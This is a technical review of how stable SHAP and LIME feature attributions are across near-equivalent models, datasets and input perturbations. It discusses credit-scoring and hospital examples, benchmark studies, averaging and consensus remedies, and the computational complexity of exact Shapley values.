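Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from bank statements (x₂). Both are in standard deviations from the mean, so both average zero, and their correlation is 0.99. The bank wants to predict a quantity that equals the average of x₁ and x₂ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Here are three possible models, with their marginal SHAP scores for an applicant whose x₁ and x₂ are both 1:

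| Model | Typical error | Prediction | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.505 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.505 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models' errors differ by 1%, and all three make the same prediction for her. Yet depending on the model, the explanation attributes that prediction entirely to the application form, entirely to the bank statements, or equally to both. Each explanation is correct about its model, but a score of 0 for the bank statements does not mean they are no guide to the outcome. *But Are You Sure?* makes the general point that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data.

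Switching to LIME doesn't help, because its default version for tabular data samples each feature independently and so gives a coefficient of zero to whichever income figure the model ignores.

The full range of explanations is wider than the table suggests. If the bank accepts any linear model whose mean squared error is within 5% of the best, the score of x₁ for this applicant can be anywhere in

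0.5 ± √(0.0125/(1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the correlation and 0.0125 is 5% of the lowest possible squared error, 0.25. With a correlation of 0.99, the range is −0.29 to 1.29, so acceptable models disagree even about whether x₁ raised the prediction. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only 0.37 to 0.63. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), derive the same pattern for ridge regression: the stronger the correlation between two features, the wider the range of possible scores.

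Conditional SHAP reduces the difference between the two models' explanations but doesn't eliminate it. It gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.505 and 0.495 for the model x₁, and 0.495 and 0.505 for the model x₂. The scores are almost identical across the two models, but a customer who receives only a ranked list will still see the order reverse.

### How much the explanations differ in practice

Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on 1,000 artificial records with four features. The true function treats x₁ and x₂ the same way. All five networks predicted well, with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for a target whose standard deviation was 4.91. For an input where x₁ and x₂ were equal, SHAP ranked x₂ above x₁ for four of the networks and x₁ above x₂ for the other, which was the second most accurate. Neither order reflects a real difference in the true function. But SHAP ranked both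 features above x₃ for all five networks, which matches the true function at that point.

Brunet and colleagues measured the effect on three real datasets about financial risk: UCI Credit Card, Give Me Some Credit and Safe Driver, which contains car-insurance records. For each dataset, they trained the best type of model, with its best settings, 100 times, changing only the random seed. They also built a more varied group by taking 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and keeping the 36 with the best validation scores. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model in each group, using the same coalitions and background records throughout so that any differences came from the models.

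The table shows how often two models from the same group had different explanations for the same person's prediction. The top three features count as different if the lists don't match or if a shared feature has a different sign. A contradiction means at least one top-three feature raised the estimated risk under one model and lowered it under the other.

| Dataset | Retrained models: different top three | Retrained models: contradiction | Competing models: different top three | Competing models: contradiction |
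|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 2.3% | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 2.4% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 13.0% |

So a bank that only retrains its model would often change a customer's list of reasons but rarely reverse the direction of one. Switching to a different model with a similar score is much riskier. Some of the disagreement about lists must come from near-ties, since swapping the third and fourth features counts as a disagreement. Each seed also split the data differently, so the competing models trained on different records, and the gap between the two groups isn't due only to the type of model. In practice, SHAP's sampling could add to the variation, since Hwang and colleagues found that reruns can differ substantially even when the model is fixed.

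Brunet and colleagues found that explanations also changed for many people whose decisions stayed the same. When the bank accepted half of all applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of decisions, far less than the share of explanations that changed. On two of the datasets, how much the models disagreed about a person's risk had almost no correlation with how much their explanations disagreed. On Give Me Some Credit, people with more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent explanations, but a bank can't find all the fragile explanations by looking only at borderline applicants.

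### Why LIME named the same feature for 27 models

In a more recent test, good models received almost identical explanations. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, California Housing and Wine Quality. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing, all gradient boosting, and 27 for wine, made up of 16 forests of independently trained trees and 11 gradient boosting models.

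They then compared the highest-scored features for pairs of models on the same input. On the wine data, LIME scored the same feature highest for all 27 models.

| | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Those that failed the sensitivity test | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few to test |
| Rank correlation between scores and sensitivity | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

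The sensitivity test checks whether a difference between two explanations matches a difference between the models. If SHAP ranks alcohol first for one model and acidity first for another, changing the alcohol level should move the first model's output more than the second's, and changing the acidity should move the second's more. Both conditions have to hold, so about three quarters of the comparisons would fail by chance, and SHAP's failure rate is close to that.

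Spieker and colleagues interpret LIME's agreement across the wine models in two incompatible ways. They say in their results that the models mirror the true importance of the features, but warn in their discussion that LIME may assign the same top feature regardless of how the models differ. They leave the question open.

Some evidence suggests that the models really agree. SHAP also ranked the same feature first in 88% of comparisons on the wine data, and most of its disagreements failed the sensitivity test. LIME's scores matched the models' sensitivities slightly better than SHAP's, but this test favours LIME because SHAP's scores aren't meant to predict the effect of a small change. Two models can be equally sensitive to alcohol near one wine and still have different SHAP scores because their predictions for other wines differ.

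LIME also tends to hide differences between models. By default, its version for tables compares average outputs between bins, and models that fit the same data well are likely to have similar averages, even if they behave differently near a particular wine. LIME can still easily distinguish the models x₁ and x₂ in the income example. If LIME ran with its defaults, the agreement among its explanations probably means that all 27 models rely heavily on the same feature, but it doesn't show that they behave the same way near each wine.

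The result also depends on which models were available. All 27 are built from decision trees, and many differ only in their random seed. This could be tested by retraining the models without the top feature. If some were still accurate enough to join the set, LIME would rank a different feature first for them, and the original agreement would be due to the choice of candidate models.

### Why no ranking can suit every good model

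Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask whether a better ranking could avoid these reversals. They want it to have three properties:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every good model.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. (This differs from the completeness property in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which requires scores to add up.)

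They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. In the income example, the model x₁ scores x₁ higher and the model x₂ scores x₂ higher. A complete ranking must put one feature first. If that feature is x₁, a stable ranking must put it first for both models, but a ranking that is faithful to the model x₂ must put x₂ first. Putting x₂ first leads to the same contradiction with the model x₁.

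The proof is sound, and it applies to any method that scores features, including SHAP and LIME. The result is less surprising than the title suggests, because it follows mostly from the assumption that good models disagree. "Stable" here means that the ranking must stay the same when the model changes, even if the models use different features. A scientist studying what causes defaults might want that, but an applicant who asks why this model refused her should not, since a change in the model can change the true answer.

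The paper is an unrefereed preprint by three independent researchers who also propose their own remedy, so its empirical claims need more caution than the proof. In their own survey of 77 public datasets, they report unstable attributions in 68%, which they consider a lower bound. Because this is a share of datasets rather than explanations, it doesn't give the chance that the reasons given to a particular customer would change.

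They describe the ranking of two correlated features as a coin flip. This follows if the features are interchangeable and training is equally likely to favour either one. In their simulation with correlated features, however, retraining reversed 16% to 19% of pairs, well below the half expected from a coin flip.

Caraker and colleagues give a plausible account of why reversals occur. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors that remain. If the first tree happens to split on x₁, it captures much of the information that x₂ also contains, so later trees gain less from splitting on x₂. With another seed, the first tree could split on x₂ instead. For two features with correlation ρ, they predict that the favoured one will have 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, which is 5.26 times as many at a correlation of 0.9. They measured ratios between 1.30 and 2.49,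 depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula gets the direction of the effect right but greatly overstates its size. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but that can't show that the formula's assumptions hold for real models.

Random forests should be less affected, since each tree trains independently and the splits even out over many trees. Lasso is at the opposite extreme in their analysis because it keeps one feature from a correlated group and sets the rest to zero.

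### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over the models and test inputs. In their simulation, averaging 25 models cut the share of reversed pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. They claim in the paper's summary that the rate is below 1% for 25 or more models, but this simulation doesn't support that.

The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. To keep reversals to 5%, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of models must be at least

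2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the two features' average scores and σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between their scores. If the gap is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the gap was only 0.15 of σ, and the formula calls for about 120. With 25 models, that pair still switched places 29.8% of the time.

DASH ranks features for the data as a whole. Because it averages absolute values, its ranking doesn't show whether a refused applicant's income helped or hurt her. A bank could instead average the models' signed scores for her application alone. In the income example, averaging the scores for the models x₁ and x₂ gives 0.5 and 0.5, the exact SHAP scores for the model (x₁ + x₂)/2. In general, the SHAP scores of an average of models are the average of their SHAP scores.

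But the averaged explanation may not describe any model in use. If the bank decides with x₁ alone, the averaged explanation gives half the credit to her bank statements, but correcting an error in those statements would not change the decision. This problem disappears if the bank also bases its decisions on the average of the models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) finds that explanations agree more closely between such ensembles than between single models. The bank has to run every model for each prediction, which also makes SHAP slower, but it may gain some accuracy. In Laberge and colleagues' example, the average of the five networks had an error of 0.42, lower than that of any single network.

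Averaging is harder to justify when the scores come from different methods. Vascotto and colleagues combined explanations of a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a record by the most similar training examples. They used a different attribution method for each model, rescaled the scores to a common length and took the mean. If one model predicted the opposite class, they reversed the signs of its scores before averaging. The average may be a useful summary of what the models have in common, but it doesn't explain how any of them reached its prediction.

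### Reporting ties or only what all good models agree on

Averaging a limited number of models will seldom produce an exact tie. In the five-network example, x₂ scored 4.65 and x₁ scored 3.90 in the averaged model, so a ranked list would still put x₂ first. To report ties, an analyst needs a rule for when a difference is too small to trust. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and treating two features as tied unless the average difference between their scores is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In their simulation, a related method that leaves features unranked when their confidence intervals overlap reversed at most 3.1% of the pairs it ranked, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

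Reporting two features as tied can also mislead, because x₁ and x₂ are equally important in the model (x₁ + x₂)/2 but not in the models that use only one of them. When two features are near-duplicates, it is often better to report one score for both. In the income example, the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1 in all three models, so "income" gets the same score whichever model the bank uses.

Laberge and colleagues prefer to report only the statements that hold for every model in the Rashomon set. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. For the five networks, it puts x₁ and x₂ above x₃ but doesn't rank x₁ against x₂. It omits x₄ because the sign of its score differs between networks. If the signs of two features' scores and the order of the features are the same in every model, the averages must have the same order, so this approach never contradicts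 averaging, though it yields fewer statements.

On real data, the explanations still had enough in common to be useful. Laberge and colleagues studied the prices of 1,446 houses and accepted any model of a certain additive type whose error was within $200 of the best. For the cheapest house, predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000, but poor quality and a small ground floor were the most important reasons for its low price in every model. The lack of a garage lowered the estimate in the best-fitting model, but not in all the others. The researchers had removed strongly correlated features, so an analyst who kept them would probably find less agreement.

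Requiring unanimity seems too strict, since a statement that 999 models support is rejected if one other model doesn't support it. But unanimity avoids a problem with majority votes, which can be circular. Suppose one model ranks debt above income above history, a second ranks income above history above debt, and a third ranks history above debt above income. Two of the three put debt above income, two put income above history, and two put history above debt, so the majority view is not a ranking. Laberge and colleagues also argue that a model that disagrees with the rest is still a good model if it meets the accuracy threshold. However, choosing the threshold is a judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what a good value is.

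Examining every good model is also hard. Their exact methods cover additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but they doubt that anyone could realistically estimate the full set of good models for neural networks. Even for forests, they examine only part of the set. In a study of census incomes, they trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest that used at least 798 of them. Any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the huge number of forests suggests. Even so, only 54% of the possible statements about signs and order held for all the forests.

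Consensus is also the wrong standard for judging a particular model. Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to the risk scores that COMPAS gave to defendants, and used integrated gradients to compare a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a lower score despite more prior offences. For their best-fitting model, the method attributed part of the difference to race. For some models with up to 2% more loss, the attribution to race had the opposite sign, so the consensus explanation left race out. Age had the largest attribution in all of them. As Laberge and colleagues make clear, this shows that one can account for the difference without race, but not that COMPAS does so. If a lender's model did penalise applicants for their race, equally accurate models that didn't would be no defence, because they would show that the lender could have avoided the discrimination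 with little loss of accuracy.

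## Do results about the methods hold on other datasets and model types?

Many findings about LIME and SHAP come from a few datasets and models. For example, Patel found that SHAP varied less than LIME between reruns, but tested only one random forest on census data. Three studies from 2026 compared the two methods more widely. Two found SHAP more stable, but the largest found LIME more stable.

### A benchmark on 32 datasets

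In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) on each of 32 tables, which had between 4 and 1,776 features and up to 76,000 records. The researchers explained predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and *feature ablation*, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures how much the output changes.

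They measured *faithfulness* by changing features and checking whether those with the highest scores changed the prediction most, on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (perfect). They measured *sensitivity* by making 20 slightly altered copies of an input and averaging how much the explanation changed, so lower values mean more stable explanations.

They tested whether explanations get worse when models perform worse by comparing cases that all three models classified correctly with cases that all three got wrong. The table shows the average of their published figures across ten bands of predictive performance.

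| Method | Faithfulness, all correct | Faithfulness, all wrong | Sensitivity, all correct | Sensitivity, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The explanations were about as stable for wrong predictions as for correct ones. This is reasonable, because a model computes both from the input features. A stable explanation is therefore no evidence that the prediction is correct.

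Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity and the distributions of the features seem to matter more than predictive performance, but their evidence for this is weaker. They tested the number of features, which correlated only weakly to moderately with faithfulness and sensitivity, and did not test the distributions separately. The number of features correlated most strongly (0.71) with a measure of how evenly an explanation spreads its scores across the features. That measure can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of features (2.3 for ten features, 4.6 for a hundred), so some correlation follows from its definition.

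LIME was the most stable method and the least faithful, possibly because of its settings. The kernel width was 0.1. With the kernel from LIME's original paper, a sample at a distance of 1 from the input would have a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, practically zero. If most samples have almost no weight, ridge regression shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so they change little when the input changes. Pereira and colleagues limit their criticism of LIME's reliability to the kernel settings they tested.

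Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per explanation, about a tenth of the SHAP library's default, so sampling noise may account for much of its sensitivity. The benchmark has no reruns on unchanged inputs to measure that noise. Feature ablation's high faithfulness is less impressive than it looks, because the test changes features in much the same way as the method does.

### Counting the features whose order is reliable

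Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, leave the input unchanged and ask how far down the ranking a user can trust the order. They run a method many times, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features' distributions p and q is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair of distributions is at least a chosen distance apart (0.9 in the main experiments).

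For two normal distributions with the same spread, a distance of 0.9 requires a gap between the averages of about 2.7 standard deviations. In the earlier LIME example, debt had a coefficient of 0.20 and income 0.19, each with a standard error of 0.0065. The gap is 1.5 standard errors and the distance is 0.72, so k is 1 and the user can't rely on the order of the top two features.

Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per case on four datasets and four types of model. The table shows how often each method had the higher k. The remaining cases were ties.

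| Dataset | Random forest | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% |
| Diabetes | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% | SHAP 100%, LIME 0% |
| Heart disease | SHAP 64%, LIME 26% | SHAP 70%, LIME 20% | SHAP 77%, LIME 10% | SHAP 87%, LIME 3% |
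| Mobile phone prices | SHAP 84%, LIME 4% | SHAP 83%, LIME 3% | SHAP 77%, LIME 7% | SHAP 80%, LIME 10% |

SHAP outperformed LIME in all 16 combinations, but the size of its lead depended on the data. For the random forest on heart disease, LIME's ranking was more reliable in about a quarter of the cases.

SHAP's perfect results on churn and diabetes also depend on what changed between reruns. With the random forest, its scores on these two datasets were almost identical every time, which suggests that the background data stayed fixed. A user who draws a new background each time shouldn't expect such consistent results. When Hwang and colleagues did this with a neural network, they often got different top-three lists on their diabetes data.

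Hwang and colleagues found that longer SHAP lists were less stable on German Credit, but this finding may also not carry over to other datasets. On the churn data, Conti and colleagues tested whether LIME's top features were clearly separate from all the others, regardless of their order. The top six passed for about 60% of cases and the top four for only about 30%. A gap after the sixth feature would produce this pattern, so the best list length may depend on where the gaps are in each dataset.

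### Tree models under small input changes

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, introduce a *credibility index* for business data. They alter each numerical feature at random by about 3%, to imitate rounding and reporting errors, and compare the new explanation with the original. The index is

max(0, 1 − Σwⱼ|φⱼ − φⱼ′| / Σwⱼ|φⱼ|)

Here φⱼ is feature j's original score and φⱼ′ is its score for an altered copy. The top sum is averaged over 20 copies. The weight wⱼ is proportional to 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. A result of 1 means the scores didn't change.

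The researchers want the index to penalise changes in the main reason for a prediction, but it measures changes in the size of the scores. In the refused loan example from the first section, the index is 0.94 when the explanation changes from A to B, which swaps the top two features, but only 0.40 when it changes from A to C, which keeps the features in the same order.

Văduva and colleagues tested four tree-based models on three datasets: telecoms customers who might leave, German Credit, and employees who might resign. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are all versions of gradient boosting. These are the results for the original training data:

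| Model | Telecoms, SHAP | Telecoms, LIME | German Credit, SHAP | German Credit, LIME | Employees, SHAP | Employees, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.954 | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.791 | 0.936 | 0.745 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.812 | 0.894 | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.669 |
| LightGBM | 0.879 | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.936 | 0.524 |
| CatBoost | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.969 | 0.713 | 0.961 | 0.652 |

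Random forests had the most stable LIME explanations on all three datasets. Văduva and colleagues call LightGBM's explanations the most fragile, and they were the least stable on average and on two of the datasets. CatBoost's were the least stable on the telecoms data, but all four models' stability scores there were within 0.03 of one another.

The models' ranking by explanation stability depends on the explanation method. Under SHAP, XGBoost was the least stable on every dataset. On the employee data, LightGBM tied for second under SHAP but came last under LIME. So a bank that chose LightGBM for its stable SHAP explanations could not assume that its LIME explanations would be stable too.

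Part of random forests' advantage comes from their smoother predictions. The rank correlation between the stability of a case's SHAP explanation and the stability of its prediction was 0.72 for random forests and 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosting models.

The results also depend on the choice of measure. Averaged over all the SHAP experiments, including those with rebalanced training data, CatBoost and random forests scored almost the same on the index, at 0.924 and 0.927. When Văduva and colleagues used a version of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's Lipschitz measure, rescaled so that 1 is best, CatBoost scored 0.31 and random forests 0.84. The Lipschitz measure counts all features equally, so one volatile but unimportant feature can greatly lower a model's score.

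### Why the studies disagree

The three studies used different measures and computed SHAP differently.

| Study | What changed | Measure | How SHAP was computed | More stable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | The input, slightly | Change in the scores | From 200 samples | LIME |
| Conti and colleagues | The random sampling | Number of clearly ordered top features | From as many samples as LIME | SHAP |
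| Văduva and colleagues | The input, by about 3% | Change in the scores relative to their size, weighted towards the top | Exactly, with Tree SHAP | SHAP |

The real conflict is between the first and last rows, because both studies changed the input. Văduva and colleagues' SHAP scores had no sampling error, whereas Pereira and colleagues' could have had a lot. LIME's settings also differed. The results are compatible if exact SHAP is more stable than LIME and roughly sampled SHAP is less stable, but confirming this would require running both versions of SHAP on the same data with the same measure.

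Two stability measures can give different results on the same dataset. On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) rates SHAP as the most consistent method and LIME as the most stable. LIME's rankings were also more stable than SHAP's in tests by Vascotto and colleagues.

Conti and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch result as a reason not to expect one method to be best in every case, and they don't claim that SHAP is always better. Anyone who claims that SHAP is more stable than LIME should therefore specify the type of SHAP, the number of samples and what the test changed.

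### OpenXAI's attempt at a common benchmark

In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) observed that earlier findings came from small experiments and might not hold elsewhere. They released a free library so that anyone could test a new method under the same conditions. It contained seven real datasets, a generator of artificial data, 16 trained models, public leaderboards, and six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP.

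The generator addresses a problem with using artificial data to check explanations. If a researcher creates labels from features A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them, a model may learn to use C and D instead and still predict well. An explanation that correctly names C and D would then count as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by making the features independent and dividing the data into well-separated clusters, each with its own set of relevant features. They prove that an accurate model must then rely on the intended features. However, researchers can't use this data to test how the methods handle correlated features, which cause many of the methods' problems.

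OpenXAI has not become the common test that its creators wanted. None of the three 2026 studies used it as a benchmark. Pereira and colleagues compare five evaluation frameworks but not OpenXAI, and say they know of no complete benchmark across many tables. The other two each introduce a new measure. *EXACT* (2024), which proposes another benchmarking platform, criticizes OpenXAI and similar toolkits for mostly assessing secondary properties instead of whether an explanation is correct.

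OpenXAI's trained models are also limited to neural networks and logistic regressions, so the random forests and boosting models in the 2026 studies would have been added to it.

### Models trained with loan-specific costs

The training objective can affect the stability of explanations even when the dataset and type of model stay the same. Most credit models treat all defaults alike, but a bank loses more when a large loan goes unpaid. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, studied models trained to account for this. They assumed that a bank loses 75% of the loan when a borrower defaults, so missing a default costs £15,000 on a £20,000 loan but £1,500 on a £2,000 loan.

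They tested logistic regression, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks, each with and without loan-specific costs, on four credit datasets. They varied the share of defaulters in the training data from 1% to 30%. For each share, they drew 25 training sets, trained a new model on each and compared the feature rankings that SHAP and LIME gave on the test data.

The cost-sensitive models saved money, but their explanations were significantly less stable, especially when defaulters were rare. Ballegeer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between cost and interpretability. A plausible reason is that a few large loans can dominate the training. With 1% defaulters, a training set of 800 loans has only eight defaulted loans, and replacing one with a much larger loan could noticeably change the model. The change in the explanations may then accurately reflect the change in the model.

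A bank can account for costs without this trade-off by training an ordinary model and then refusing large loans at a lower estimated risk than small ones. The model's raw outputs stay the same, so SHAP and LIME explanations of those outputs don't change either.

Another common adjustment is to add artificial records of the rarer outcome with a method called SMOTE. Văduva and colleagues found that this hardly affected the random forest's SHAP explanations on the telecoms data, where the credibility index went from 0.954 to 0.955. On the employee data, the index fell from 0.936 to 0.772 for the random forest and to 0.700 for LightGBM. The rarer outcome made up a smaller share of the employee data (16% had resigned) than of the telecoms data (27% of customers had left), but three datasets are too few to show that this caused the larger drop.

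These problems don't show up in standard performance figures. Using artificial and real data, *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) finds that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability.

### Does a ranking carry over to another population?

A researcher may find that age is the most important feature at one hospital and want to know whether this holds at another. A change in the ranking could come from differences in the patients, the model or the background data. The ranking could also stay the same despite such differences if their effects cancel out.

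Suppose hospital A trains a model in which each year of age adds 0.01 to a patient's risk score and each earlier admission adds 0.05. Its patients' ages are 15 years from the mean on average, and their numbers of admissions are 2 from the mean. Hospital B's patients are nearly all elderly, so their ages are only 5 years from the mean, but their admissions vary as much as at A. In B's own model, a year of age adds 0.025 and an admission adds 0.04. The usual global measure of importance is the average absolute SHAP score. With each hospital's own patients as background, the results are:

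| Model | Patients | Age | Earlier admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's | Hospital A's | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Hospital A's | Hospital B's | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hospital B's | Hospital A's | 0.375 | 0.08 |
| Hospital B's | Hospital B's | 0.125 | 0.08 |

If hospital B uses A's model, age becomes less important than admissions because B's patients differ less in age. If each hospital trains its own model, age ranks first at both. A researcher who compared only these two rankings would conclude that the finding had carried over, and would miss that a year of age has two and a half times as much effect in B's model as in A's.

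The background data can also change a feature's importance. Suppose the average age is 50 at A and 75 at B, and all of B's patients are over 50. If B uses A's model and also keeps A's patients as background, the importance of age is 0.25 instead of 0.05, and age ranks first. Both figures are correct, but 0.25 comes from comparing B's patients with A's, and 0.05 comes from comparing B's patients with one another.

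Random variation in the background sample has a smaller effect. If ages at A have a standard deviation of 19 years, the average age of 100 sampled patients has a standard error of 1.9 years. A new sample would typically move every patient's age score by about 0.02.

To separate the causes, a researcher can first rerun SHAP with several background samples from the same hospital to see how much the ranking varies by chance. The researcher can then apply the same model to the second hospital's patients, once with the old background and once with the new, before retraining the model. Conditional SHAP needs particular care because its scores also depend on how the features are correlated at each hospital.

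The credit studies cover parts of this procedure. Hwang and colleagues varied the background, and Brunet and colleagues varied the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) also compared models, using credit card data from Taiwan, and found that the strongest and weakest predictors tended to keep their SHAP ranks. It advises lenders to scrutinize a high-ranking predictor further if its rank is unstable before giving it to a customer as a reason. Ballegeer and colleagues changed the training population and retrained the model at the same time, so their results can't separate the two effects. None of these studies tested one fixed model on a new population, so they don't show whether a ranking from elsewhere will hold for a hospital's own patients.

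### The same small datasets

The evidence is also less varied than it might seem from the number of studies, because several use the same datasets. OpenXAI, the credibility index study, Hwang and colleagues' experiments and Krishna and colleagues' work on disagreement all use German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) tested seven methods on just three datasets, including German Credit and COMPAS. If several studies agree on German Credit, their agreement may reflect something particular to the dataset.

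Datasets with the same name can also differ between studies. COMPAS has 6,172 records in OpenXAI and 18,876 in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Give Me Some Credit has 102,209 records in OpenXAI, 112,915 in Ballegeer and colleagues' study and 45,000 in Hwang and colleagues' study. Studies that disagree about one of these datasets may have used different records.

The models tested are mostly small. None of the three 2026 studies tested a neural network, and two of them leave text, images and time series to future work. Their results are relevant to a bank that uses gradient boosting, but provide little evidence about a large language model or an image classifier.

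Researchers also measure stability more often than correctness. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect k-stability doesn't show that the scores are right. Of the three 2026 studies, only Pereira and colleagues' also measured faithfulness. But *EXACT* warns that common faithfulness measures, as well as robustness measures, can reward explanations that give high scores to suppressor variables, such as the sensor that recorded only noise.

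## Why do the methods degrade when there are many features?

As the number of features grows, SHAP estimates its scores from a smaller share of the possible coalitions, and fewer of LIME's samples resemble the input. The scores also tend to get smaller and harder to rank. Analysts can group features to reduce their number, but the explanation then depends on how they chose the groups. These problems are most serious for images and text, where one input can have hundreds or thousands of features.

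### The number of coalitions

Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues allowed Kernel SHAP at most 1,024 coalitions per explanation, and the share this covers falls quickly:

| Features | Coalitions | Share covered by 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | All |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | About one in a million |

Kernel SHAP can be accurate even when it samples a small share of the coalitions, just as a poll of 1,000 people can be as accurate for a large country as for a small one. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, about 30 well-chosen coalitions are enough to find the exact scores for 30 features. Small samples cause errors when features interact, because a feature's contribution then varies from one coalition to the next.

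The regression also has more scores to estimate. The SHAP library's default budget is about 188 coalitions per feature for a model with 11 features, but only four per feature for a model with 1,000.

Permutation sampling avoids the regression but requires a lot of computation. If a feature's contributions always lie between −1 and 1, its average over 10,000 random orders has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. But scoring 1,000 features takes about 10 million coalition values. Even an error of 0.01 could be too large, because if 1,000 features share a total of 0.50, their average score is 0.0005.

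### When exact scores are feasible

For some models, an algorithm can compute exact scores without going through every coalition. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that for independent features, computing exact SHAP scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of the proof is simple, because the scores add up to the prediction minus the average, so you can work out the average from them.

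The other direction works because the Shapley formula needs only the total value of all coalitions of each size. Suppose every feature is yes or no. If we make each feature more likely to match the applicant's, the model's average output becomes a weighted sum of those totals, with known weights. Repeating this with different probabilities gives enough linear equations to solve for the totals.

The average output is easy to compute for a linear regression or a decision tree. For the probability from a logistic regression, computing the average is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. The running time of every known algorithm for such problems grows exponentially in the worst case.

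*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares marginal and conditional SHAP. It allows features to be correlated, as long as a hidden Markov model (in which an unobserved state generates the features one by one) can describe them. In the table, "efficient" means the running time grows as a power of the problem's size.

| Output being explained | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
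|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Efficient | Hard |
| A decision tree, or the sum of many trees' outputs | Efficient | Hard |
| The class chosen by a vote of many trees | Hard | Hard |
| A neural network | Hard | Hard |

A bank can efficiently compute exact marginal scores for a forest's average risk estimate, but not for its majority vote to accept or refuse. For neural networks, computing exact scores stays hard even when SHAP compares the input with a single reference record. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that no adjustment could make Tree SHAP efficiently compute exact conditional scores from a dataset, unless a standard assumption of computer science is false.

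*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for computing SHAP values in another class of models, those that store a function as a network of small connected tables. When the tables form a chain, the algorithm is efficient and many processors can share the work. The paper also applies its analysis to binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values.

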